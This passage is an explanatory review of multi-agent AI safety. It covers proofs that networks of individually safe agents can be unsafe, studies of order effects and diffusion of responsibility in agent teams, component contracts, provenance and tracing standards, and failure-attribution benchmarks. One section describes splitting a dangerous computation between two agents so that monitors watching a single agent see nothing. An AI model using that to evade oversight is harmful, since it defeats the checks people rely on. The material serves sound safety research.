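The theorem establishes only that such unsafe combinations exist. To find out how common the underlying structure is, Spera examined 900 runs from two public collections in which an AI system used several tools. Of these, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one step that needed several capabilities jointly, with shares of 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. Spera gives the example of an agent that can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa clearance. The runs were everyday tasks, and nothing forbidden resulted from the joint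 steps. The 42.6% therefore measures how often tasks have the structure that makes Spera's failure possible, not how often runs are unsafe. An automatic rule identified many of the joint steps, and a replication on two further collections was still pending.

The theorem rules out only checks of one component at a time. Anyone who has the full list of rules can compute the closure of the whole network quickly, in time roughly proportional to the size of the list. In practice, writing the list is the hard part, because somebody has to think of empty homes before any program can check for them.

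There is some experimental evidence that such combinations arise without anyone planning them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied a single agent whose memory, instructions and tools change as it gains experience. They selected pairs of changes where the agent stayed safe and useful with either change alone, then applied both. In their example, one change adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another lets the group access a bank account, so together they give Bob access to the account. They found 43 unsafe pairs across three sets of test tasks, at widely varying rates: 22 of 157, 2 of 11, and 19 of 1,243. They also found 18 unsafe sets of three changes in which every single change and every pair was safe, so testing all the pairs would have missed them. The parts all belong to one agent running on one model, Qwen3-32B, so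 these rates don't carry over to networks of separate agents, but the mechanism is the one in Spera's theorem.

### Why a list of approved agents is not enough

Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no certified list from which a buyer may combine any agents can allow all the safe combinations and no others. For each number k, their proof uses a sender, which transmits k and stops, and a receiver, which runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are unsafe together only if their numbers match.

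Suppose there were a list such that a pair of agents is safe exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are unsafe together, so the list cannot exist.

An inspector could fairly object that the receivers were never safe, since they contain a dangerous program and pass the test only because nobody sent them a message during it. A stricter inspector would try every possible message and leave all the receivers off the list. This would exclude some harmless pairs, but a cautious buyer could accept that, and the proof does not rule out such a list.

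Franco and Gershenson's second construction also defeats the strict inspector. One agent runs the first half of a dangerous computation and sends the result to another agent, which runs the second half. Neither half is dangerous, whatever messages arrive, so a monitor that watches only one agent would detect no danger. A monitor with access to both agents could in principle put the halves together, but the agents may belong to different companies. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of models produced code with security holes in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models in isolation.

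These results show that a network can be unsafe even if each of its components is safe when tested alone, and no improvement in that kind of testing will change this. How much it matters for an ordinary network, where nobody is trying to split up a dangerous program, depends on how agents behave when they work together.

### Order effects and errors that spread

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, tested whether the arrangement of agents matters when the agents stay the same. They generated 5,760 fictional loan applications, gave four roles to copies of one model (consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager), and varied the order of these agents in a chain. Each agent received the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

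| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The applications, instructions and model stayed the same while the order of the roles changed. With the smallest model, the approval rate varied by 59 percentage points across the different orders. Chains that began with the risk manager approved the fewest applications. The position paper argues that larger models make such effects stronger, but its own figures show a much smaller range, about 21 points, for the two larger models. A bank would still not want its approval rate to change by 21 points because an engineer reordered the roles.

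The larger models did worse at correcting earlier agents' errors. In chains of the small model, the agents agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and later agents corrected 20% of earlier errors. In chains of the large models, agreement was above 99.9% and correction below 0.1%. The later agents must often be following the earlier ones, not just agreeing because the first agent was right, since the approval rate changes by 21 points when the four roles are reordered. The three later agents therefore add almost no review, and in the earlier arithmetic each counts as a check that catches close to 0% of errors.

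Bajaj and colleagues also tried a parallel arrangement, in which the four agents worked separately and a fifth copy of the model judged their answers. Order no longer mattered, but the smallest model now approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores, which makes its assessment useless to a lender. The 70B model still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. This large effect of model size doesn't fit well with the paper's thesis that arrangement matters rather than scale. All three models date from 2024, and the applications were artificial. The experiment shows that order can dominate a result, and that testing agents in one order is weak evidence of how they will perform in another.

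### Teams where nobody checks the whole

Researchers were cataloguing the failures of multi-agent systems before these experiments. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts observed failures into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the finished task. Such a catalogue describes what goes wrong but doesn't show how much worse a team does than one agent with the same job.

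Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues made that comparison in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents would sacrifice, because no program could meet both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445.

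Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict a team's performance from the model's strength or from the team's record on another task.

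Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, social psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others in their group could deal with it. Another model checked the transcripts for whether any agent had done three things: run the assembled program on real data, found harmful results, and tried to fix them. Teams did these less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the analysis controlled for the three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and on the recommender task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. But it fits a product manager's account to Balayn and colleagues that in human organisations each party trusts that a problem belongs to someone else down the line.

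The remedies provide a more direct test. A group chat helped some models but was unreliable. Peer review did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole also failed to close it. Appointing one coder as safety lead and letting it change any file helped more. On the sepsis task, this worked for three of the five models and unevenly for the other two. A safety document that the project manager wrote before dividing the work had a modest effect by itself. Only the document and the safety lead together reliably brought teams back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, the combination came within a few points for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

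The single agent is a debatable standard because it also had to sacrifice one of the goals, and the study covers only one company's models. The failure of the reviews still seems important. Each coder could do its own part well, and a reviewer could correctly approve that part, without anyone running the whole program on a patient's record.

The agents on these teams all served the same party. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people and share something scarce. It built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared teams of these agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another.

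| Setting | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.2% | 84.6% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as teams did.

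The causes varied. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. In the clinic, the setting closest to the home-care service, missing information explains only part of the trouble. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed when the facts were spread out, some agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams also did better when the agents could not message one another (81.0% against 69.5%), although they still shared a calendar and patient notes.

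These gaps can change with the agents' instructions. When the clinic agents received explicit rules, such as never sending an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, Opus 5 teams rose to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios. That was higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator didn't have the new rules, which might have improved its result too. A coordinator is also unrealistic for many networks, because people who use different companies' agents usually can't agree to merge them.

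Both studies found that a team of agents can perform much worse than its members do alone. They also found that the loss depends on who may act on the whole result, which rules apply at the handover, and what each agent has to read first, all of which can be changed.

### Contracts between components

Engineers can make such arrangements explicit with *assume-guarantee* reasoning, a general method that supplies the kind of rule Premise 2 requires. Each component gets a *contract* that states what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. Suppose component i guarantees Gᵢ whenever its assumption Aᵢ holds. If A₁ holds at the start and each guarantee Gᵢ implies the next assumption Aᵢ₊₁, then the last guarantee holds for the whole chain. Spera traces this method back to work by Jones in 1983 on programs that interfere with one another.

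Contracts for the home-care network might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The patient is wearing it | Every reading carries the time it was taken |
| Risk model | The reading is less than an hour old | The score meets a stated error rate, and the reading's time goes with it |
| Language model | A score and a time are present | The summary gives both and leaves out nothing urgent |
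| Scheduling agent | The summary describes the patient's urgency correctly | Every urgent patient has a visit within a day |

Writing the table exposes a fault. The sensor guarantees a timestamp, but the risk model requires a *recent* one, and an accurately timestamped reading can still be four days old. The timestamp check belongs between the two. The contracts also establish who was responsible for handling an undated reading.

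A learned component can't meet its guarantee every time. If each of the four components violates its contract on at most 5% of runs, the network meets the final guarantee on at least 80% of runs, the same lower bound as at the start of this section. Contracts prevent failures caused by mismatches between components, but they don't make any component more accurate.

Spera also objects that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed set of components against a property specified in advance, whereas in the three-part counterexample neither component breaks any guarantee. This is correct, but an engineer can respond by adding a guarantee. The language model's contract could forbid mentioning hospital stays in summaries that go to a component with addresses. That works once somebody has recognised that a list of empty homes is dangerous, but it works less well for agents that pick up new tools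 while they run, because each new tool can create combinations that no contract covers.

Many components now communicate in ordinary prose, which is harder to check than structured data. Code can check that a field contains a time from the last hour, but it can't check in the same way that a summary "leaves out nothing urgent". Even an accurate message may not have the intended effect. Bajaj and colleagues found that hedged wording such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised loan denials by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data, though a contract that guarantees true statements would allow both.

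One possible remedy is to have a model translate the prose into a formal language that a program can check. The translation may be wrong, so a careful engineer would ask for two and compare them. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested this approach on descriptions of programming tasks. When two translations into the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning in about 25% of pairs on one set of tasks and 10% on another. Using two different formal languages lowered the figures to about 22% and 6%. Comparison would therefore expose most of these double errors, but two matching translations can still both be wrong. Patient notes are usually vaguer than programming tasks, so the method would probably do worse on them.

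It also matters who enforces the contract. In the group-order setting of Paliskara and colleagues, the agent that placed the order had been sent the relevant request in 94–99% of team runs, but the request had reached the text the agent was working from in only 47–67% of runs by the time it committed the order. Written house rules against early checkout and against overriding others helped the Claude teams somewhat but left them well below the coordinator. A check in the platform's code, which blocked checkout while messages were unread, helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with this check, 73.1% succeeded, against 45.5% when they reran them unchanged. The check guarantees only that the agent has received all its messages, not that it interprets them correctly, so missing messages were evidently a large part of the problem.

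This suggests that the home-care service could split the work between code and the language model. Code can send the patient's identity, the score and the time of the reading directly to the scheduling agent, bypassing the language model, so that no summary can lose them. Contracts can cover these fields fully. The prose then carries whatever nobody thought to make a field for, such as a remark that the patient sounded confused on the telephone. Contracts can't specify much about such remarks in advance, but they are a large part of the reason for having a language model in the network.

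## Recording where information came from and what changed it

Contracts set out what should happen at each handover between components, but finding out what happened on a particular run requires a record. With a good record, the home-care service's engineers could trace the postponed visit back to the reading that had no timestamp. Such a record would weaken Premise 3, at least on the weak reading, where users cannot see the information flow only because no product shows it to them.

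*Traceability* is how well someone can follow an output back to the inputs, components and steps that produced it. *Provenance* is the recorded origin and history of a piece of information. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of one run of a network.

### Traceability and its neighbours

*Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026), which proposes automatic checks on AI systems before release, gives a demanding example of traceability. An investigator should be able to trace a single prediction back to the exact version of the model, its training run, its training data and the steps that prepared those data.

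A system is *transparent* if its owner discloses how it works. The home-care service could publish a full description of all four components, with test results, and still be unable to find the reading behind one patient's place on the list. To find it, the engineers need a record of the run that produced the list, which a general description of the system doesn't include.

*Explainability* concerns the reasons for an output. Muhammad and colleagues require explanations to be faithful to how the model reached its result, stable under small changes to the input, and usable by the people who receive them. An explanation that the risk model's score was low because the patient's heart rate was slow and steady might meet all of these conditions. It would also reassure everyone about a score that came from an old reading. Muhammad and colleagues give each system an index for traceability and another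 for explainability, and base its readiness score on the lower of the two, so that good explanations can't make up for missing records.

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes *observability* as the ability to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. A chart of how many readings arrive each day without a timestamp would make the home-care network more observable. It might show that a batch of sensors malfunctioned on Monday, but it wouldn't identify the patients whose visits were rescheduled as a result.

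A system is *auditable* if an outsider can check what happened against a rule. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), uses the consortium's own publishing as an example. Every working draft must follow a formal request, and auditors can check that it did by using a record of drafts and requests. The home-care engineers may be able to trace any visit list through their files, but if they can also edit those files and the company has no written limit on the age of a reading, an auditor would have little reason to believe the files and no rule to apply.

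### Tracing food and tracing information

European Union law already requires food businesses to trace a product one step back, to whoever supplied it, and one step forward, to whoever received it. No business needs to know the whole chain, because an investigator can follow it from one business to the next. *Traceability and Anti-Counterfeiting in Agri-Food Supply Chains* (Sebti, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) says that tracing depends on knowing what the product is, recording what happens to it, and linking these events across time and between organisations.

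The companies in the home-care network could do the same, each logging what it received and what it sent. But information is harder to trace than milk. A batch of milk is in one place at a time, a dairy can't ship more than it took in without adding something, and a laboratory can sometimes tell where a sample came from. A program can copy a sensor reading a thousand times and leave the original in place, and a risk model can merge the reading with twenty other values into one number. Once the language model has turned that number into "the patient is stable", the text contains no identifier, and no test of it could show which sensor the reading came from.

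A dairy tank may hold milk from fifty farms, so the dairy gives the tank its own number and keeps a list of the farms. The same method works for information if each component that merges or rewrites something records which inputs went into the output. That link can rarely be reconstructed later from the output alone.

Information is also harder to recall than a product that a supermarket can take off the shelf. By the time somebody discovers the stale reading, "stable" may already be in the patient's notes, another agent's memory and next week's risk score. Withdrawing it means finding everything derived from it.

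### The home-care network as a provenance graph

W3C's standard for provenance records, PROV, has been stable since April 2013. Its graphs contain three types of node. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a car. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

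The relations have plain names. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and one entity *was derived from* another. An activity *was associated with* an agent, and an agent may have *acted on behalf of* another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The home-care run then looks like this:

| Entity | Generated by | Which used | Responsible agent | Time generated |
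|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Measuring | – | Sensor, on behalf of its maker | – |
| Risk score | Scoring | Reading | Risk model, on behalf of its supplier | 09:00 |
| Summary | Summarising | Risk score | Language model, on behalf of its supplier | 09:01 |
| Visit list | Scheduling | Summary | Scheduling agent, on behalf of its firm | 09:05 |

The graph can still be valid with the gap in the first row, because PROV treats times as optional. A record of an entity's generation needs only one of several details, such as the activity that produced the entity. Software that checked only for conformity with PROV would accept the undated reading, so the service has to add its own rule that readings need a time.

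W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) expresses these graphs in a form that ordinary database tools can search. In SPARQL, the usual query language for this form, an engineer could look for the fault as follows:

```
SELECT ?item WHERE {
  :visit_list (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+ ?item .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?item prov:generatedAtTime ?time }
}
```

The second line traces the visit list back to the activity that generated it, then to whatever that activity used, and repeats these steps until nothing is left to trace. The third line keeps only the items with no recorded time of generation, so the query returns the reading. The service could also use the record as a check by running this query on every list before the nurses receive it. The query would need to compare each time with a limit to also catch a reading with a four-day-old timestamp.

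Logging software can easily hide a missing measurement time, because it often stamps whatever it receives with the current time. If it entered 09:00 as the time of the reading, the table would have no gap, the query would return nothing, and the record would contain a false statement that looks ordinary. Someone has to decide in advance to store the times of measurement and arrival in separate fields, and to leave the first empty if nobody knows it.

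PROV also separates use from derivation. If an artist mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, the activity of painting used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that a derivation took place, which is difficult to do for a language model. If the model received a risk score and three pages of notes, the graph can reliably record that it used all of them. But any statement about which of them affected the word "stable" is a claim about what happened inside the model, so a "was derived from" link that a program adds automatically is a guess.

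### Adding prompts, responses and tool calls

In the table above, the summary comes from an activity that used a score. An engineer who suspects the language model is at fault needs more detail, including the instructions it received and the exact text it returned. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to record this detail. An AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call becomes an activity. A model call used a prompt and a particular model with particular settings, and it generated a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. The terms follow the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. To capture these records, a programmer adds one line above the code of each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves the inputs and outputs.

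They tried the system on a workflow designed around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer of metal. A physics model on a supercomputer uses these data to predict the effects of different settings for the next layer, and another program scores the options. An agent then uses GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose one. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the demonstration mimicked the planned workflow across the three kinds of site.

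The graph supported five queries:

- What was the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
- What options did the agent have at layer 2, and what reasons did the model give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did faulty data start, and what did they affect?

Souza and colleagues call this evaluation preliminary, and they give no figures for how complete the records were or how much delay and storage capture added. The evaluation shows that one graph can hold all these links and that people can run useful queries on it.

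In the home-care network, a stored prompt would quickly settle a dispute over whether the language model could have detected that the score was out of date. The model could not have done so if the prompt contained the score but not the time of the reading.

Some of the five queries return less than they appear to. The reasons returned by the second query come from the model's response and may have had little to do with its choice, which is why Muhammad and colleagues ask for faithfulness separately. The fifth query returns the route that faulty data took, but it does not identify which step was at fault, which is often harder to determine.

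Loops also produce long histories. Each decision about a layer uses the previous decision, so the history of the last one includes all the others. With six recorded items per layer (sensor data, predicted result, scores, prompt, response and decision), a print of a thousand layers gives a history of about 6,000 items. The answer to the first query would be complete but of little use until somebody narrowed it down. The first implementation records only an agent's name and identifier, although the model has room for version numbers, so the graph would not show whether a supplier had changed the agent between two layers.

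### Run-time traces, signed files and lists of parts

Most companies will not build a PROV graph for every run. They are more likely to have one or more of the following records, which they or their suppliers make at different times and for different purposes.

| Record | When someone makes it | Home-care question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time trace | While the network runs | Which model wrote this summary, and when? |
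| Signed content credential | When someone creates or edits a file | Has anyone altered this photograph of a wound? |
| Bill of materials | When a supplier releases a model or dataset | Which datasets did the supplier use to train the risk model? |

Software engineers have long used run-time traces. The program records each operation as a *span* with a start and an end, and spans that share an identifier make up the trace of one run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for a span's fields so that different companies' tools can read each other's traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as creating an agent, calling it and executing a tool. For a call to an agent, the fields include the provider, the model, the agent's name and version, and the number of input and output tokens (pieces of text).

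These fields may be wrong or missing. The provider's name is only the tracing software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider, since many companies offer models through the same interface. The conventions have separate fields for the model the caller requested and the model that responded. An investigator would want the second, which the conventions recommend recording but don't require.

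The project published these names before finishing them, and all its conventions for generative AI still had the status "Development" in 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice has replaced the old page. A company that adopts the conventions today will probably have to rename fields later, and traces from two suppliers may follow different versions.

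The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) takes a different approach with its Content Credentials, which travel with a file. According to C2PA, the basic unit is an *assertion*, a statement about the file, such as who made it, which device captured it or how someone edited it. Software combines the assertions into a *claim* and signs it. The signature also covers a *hash* of the content, a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if even one pixel does. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate. C2PA (2025) says it uses X.509 certificates, the type that secures websites, because it preferred proven technology to new inventions. The reader has to trust the authorities that issue these certificates, the kind of arrangement Christianson criticised.

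C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of the specification on 5 January, and imgkey's *specifications index*, an independent list, gives 2.4 as the current version. An international standard based on the specification, ISO 22144, is in preparation, and the German standards body DIN lists a draft from January 2025 on its page *Authenticity of information*. Adoption is voluntary, and C2PA describes it as "opt-in". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members in the community that promotes the system, but this figure doesn't show how many files carry credentials. As long as most files have none, the lack of credentials doesn't make a photograph suspicious.

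Content credentials suit files that people publish or exchange, but are less suited to a risk score that one program passes to another. They also don't carry over to a paraphrase. If a language model summarises a signed document, the summary is a new text, and it has a signed history only if the summarising software creates one.

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. For an AI model, these include the model it was adapted from, the training datasets, the software libraries and their licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two open formats designed for software, now have fields for models and datasets. CycloneDX added them in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX in version 3.0 in 2024. Such a list is most useful when a dataset turns out to be corrupt and companies need to know whether they depend on it. It doesn't record individual runs, so it can't help with a missing timestamp.

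A bill of materials can also go out of date. Muhammad and colleagues observe that models, datasets, prompts and settings change with frequent releases, while many reviews happen at fixed points and fall behind what is running. To avoid this, a trace needs to include the exact version of each component, so that an engineer can reliably match the trace to the bill of materials for that version.

### Authentic records of wrong information

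Suppose the sensor's maker has the sensor sign every reading. The old reading then arrives with a valid signature. It came from the right device and nobody altered it on the way, but it is still wrong about the patient's condition today. The record has *integrity* because nobody has changed it since it was created, but the information in it lacks *correctness* because it doesn't match the facts.

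Adding the time to the signed message would expose this particular fault, but not others. The sensor's clock may be wrong. A patient's husband may have put on the patient's sensor by mistake, so that a signed, recent and accurate reading describes the wrong person. Sebti and colleagues describe the same problem with food, where tracing can follow a label perfectly even though somebody has swapped the contents of the package. They conclude that traceability ensures authenticity only when combined with a reliable check of the product's identity. The sensor would similarly need a check that the right patient is wearing it, which no improvement to the log can replace.

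Provenance can still be indirect evidence of correctness. W3C says people can use it to assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness, partly because they may know something about the source. Records also let people build up that knowledge. If the service can connect visits to readings and later learns which readings were right, it can count the sensor's good and bad readings itself. After 36 good readings and 2 bad ones, the uncertainty about the sensor would be 0.05, compared with 0.307 at the end of the earlier chain of recommendations.

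Lee and Lee (2023), in *Provenance-Based Trust-Aware Requirements Engineering Framework for Self-Adaptive Systems*, go further and propose using the recorded history of a system's behaviour to decide whether another system should cooperate with it. They object that existing methods reduce trust to a simple score, which loses most of what a history contains. This is a good reason to keep the history, but the nurse has no time to read it, so someone will have to condense it again.

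### Missing logs and private data

A chain of records is complete only if every party keeps its part. If each of the four home-care companies has a usable record of 95% of runs, and the gaps are independent, all four will have usable records for about 81% of runs (0.95⁴). Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of runs to save money. If each company independently keeps one run in ten, all four will keep the same run only once in 10,000. If they agree on which runs to keep, all four will keep one run in ten, but they will still probably miss the run with the stale reading.

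Two complete records may also be impossible to connect, because the sensor's maker identifies its records by device and the scheduling firm identifies its records by patient. PROV can express that two descriptions refer to the same thing, but someone has to know that they do. A partial chain is still useful, because if the scheduling firm's log contains the summary and the score, its engineers can rule out a scheduling error even if the sensor's maker kept no records.

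Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that tracing software not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. The default trace of the home-care run would therefore show that a model wrote a summary at 09:01, but would omit the score it received and the summary itself. An engineer would need both to find out why a visit moved.

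Storage seems the smaller obstacle, at least for text. If a service runs the network once an hour for each of 1,000 patients and stores 20 kilobytes of prompts and responses per run, it accumulates about 175 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to keep. Raw signals take much more space. A heart trace with 250 two-byte samples a second comes to about 43 megabytes per patient per day, or nearly 16 terabytes a year for the whole service.

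Privacy is a harder problem because a full trace amounts to a second copy of the patient's medical notes, spread over four companies. Even a trace without the contents can be revealing, since it may show that a heart-risk model scored a particular person every hour. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the contents elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only references in the trace. An investigator can then see the route first and request the contents of one step. But a reference is useless once the contents have been deleted, so the company has to decide how long to keep them, based on how long after a visit someone might still need to ask about it.

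Storing a hash of a document's contents lets a company check later that a document somebody produces is the original, without keeping a copy. But a hash of simple data can reveal the data. A heart rate between 40 and 180 has only 141 possible whole-number values, so anyone with the hash can hash them all and find the match. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this, but companies have to look after the secret numbers.

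### Shared ledgers

Everything so far assumes that the companies keep honest logs. After a patient reaches hospital, the sensor's maker might be tempted to add the missing timestamp. A shared ledger is meant to make such changes detectable. In a blockchain, the best-known type, each block of entries includes a hash of the previous block, and several parties hold copies. Anyone who changes an old entry has to change every later block as well, and the altered chain will no longer match the other parties' copies.

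Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, survey proposals to use such ledgers where agents with different owners meet without a common system for identity, permissions, audit or payment. They say a ledger can hold agents' credentials, the permissions agents pass to one another, evidence of provenance and commitments to do a task. They caution that a blockchain can't by itself establish that a model's reasoning is correct or that information is true. In the home-care case, for example, it would preserve the stale reading without showing that it was out of date.

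A ledger can help prevent missing logs if the parties tie logging to something they want, such as payment. Programs on the ledger, known as smart contracts, can withhold payment until certain conditions are met, such as the supplier posting its record of the task. This gives the supplier a reason to post a record, although the record may be wrong or nearly empty.

A ledger is worse than an ordinary log for private data because its entries can't be deleted, for the same reason they can't be tampered with. The data is usually kept elsewhere and only its hashes are posted to the ledger, but this brings back the problem of the 141 heart rates. Storage costs are also higher because several parties store each entry.

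The case for a ledger therefore depends mostly on whether the parties have someone they all trust to keep the record. Zhu and colleagues treat it as an open question which problems need decentralised verification. A ledger is appealing in an open market, where an agent may hire another agent whose owner it has never dealt with. Four companies with contracts and a common customer can get most of the benefit more cheaply if each sender signs what it sends and each recipient returns a signed receipt with the time. They can then trace information one step back and one step forward, as the food industry does. The risk model's supplier would hold a signed reading with no date on it, and the sensor's maker would hold a receipt proving that the supplier had accepted it.

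## Finding the component that caused a failure

With signed messages and receipts, the home-care engineers could follow the postponed visit back to a reading with no date on it, but they would still have to decide which component was at fault. *Failure attribution* means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failure. A component is at fault if it did not do what it should have done, and that fault caused the failure only if the run would have gone better without it. Even a complete trace is not enough to establish either point, because it records only what happened.

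### Two definitions of the decisive error

The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, turned failure attribution into a task with a score. Its target is the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, put this into symbols. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if step i had been correct. The decisive step is then

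i* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }.

In the home-care network, a current reading from the sensor would have led to a high score, and the patient would have kept the visit. The risk model could also have prevented the failure by rejecting the undated reading, but it acted later. The decisive step is defined as the earliest such step, so it is the sensor's.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant. It looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and doesn't count failure as inevitable while a component meant to catch the mistake still has the chance to do so. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should detect such inventions misses it. The paper attributes the failure to the verifier, whereas the Who&When definition would normally point to the first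 agent.

Under the TraceElephant definition, which component of the home-care network is at fault depends on what each component was supposed to do. If the risk model's supplier had agreed to reject undated readings, the risk model is at fault. If nobody was responsible for rejecting them, the sensor is at fault under both definitions. The messages between the components are identical in the two cases, so the engineers also need to check the contracts to tell which case applies.

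The Who&When answer identifies where bad information entered the network, while the TraceElephant answer identifies the safeguard that failed. The TraceElephant answer is probably better for deciding what to fix first, because repairing the safeguard would also stop undated readings from other sensors. But that answer could also excuse a careless sensor maker whenever somebody downstream has promised to check.

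The first definition can fail to identify a decisive error when two components are faulty. Suppose the language model would have left a high score out of its summary that day. Correcting only the sensor would not have saved the visit, and neither would correcting only the language model. The run therefore has no decisive error under this definition, even though both components were faulty.

The formal version of the TraceElephant definition has a different weakness because it treats failure as inevitable only if *every* feasible continuation of the run fails. Language models' outputs vary randomly, so a continuation that succeeds by chance is almost always feasible. Under a literal reading, failure would therefore rarely count as inevitable before the last step. In practice, annotators have to judge what each component could reasonably have been expected to do.

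### Adding the missing inputs

The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Its expert annotators needed 23 to 31 hours each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. Automated methods named the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the right step in at most 14.2%. The annotators did not re-run the systems, so the labels are expert judgements about what a correction would have achieved.

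These scores could be low because the traces were incomplete or because the methods were poor. As Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench*, the score alone can't distinguish the two. The Who&When traces are incomplete, since they contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for at least 21% of these failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from such logs.

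TraceElephant allows a fairer test of how much the record helps. It contains 220 failures from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, a fixed team under a coordinator; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. The traces include every input, along with metadata describing the agents' roles, tools and code. Chen and colleagues tested the same method with different amounts of this material. The method was an agent, running on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could look up individual steps in the trace.

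| Material available to the method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, with the chance to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

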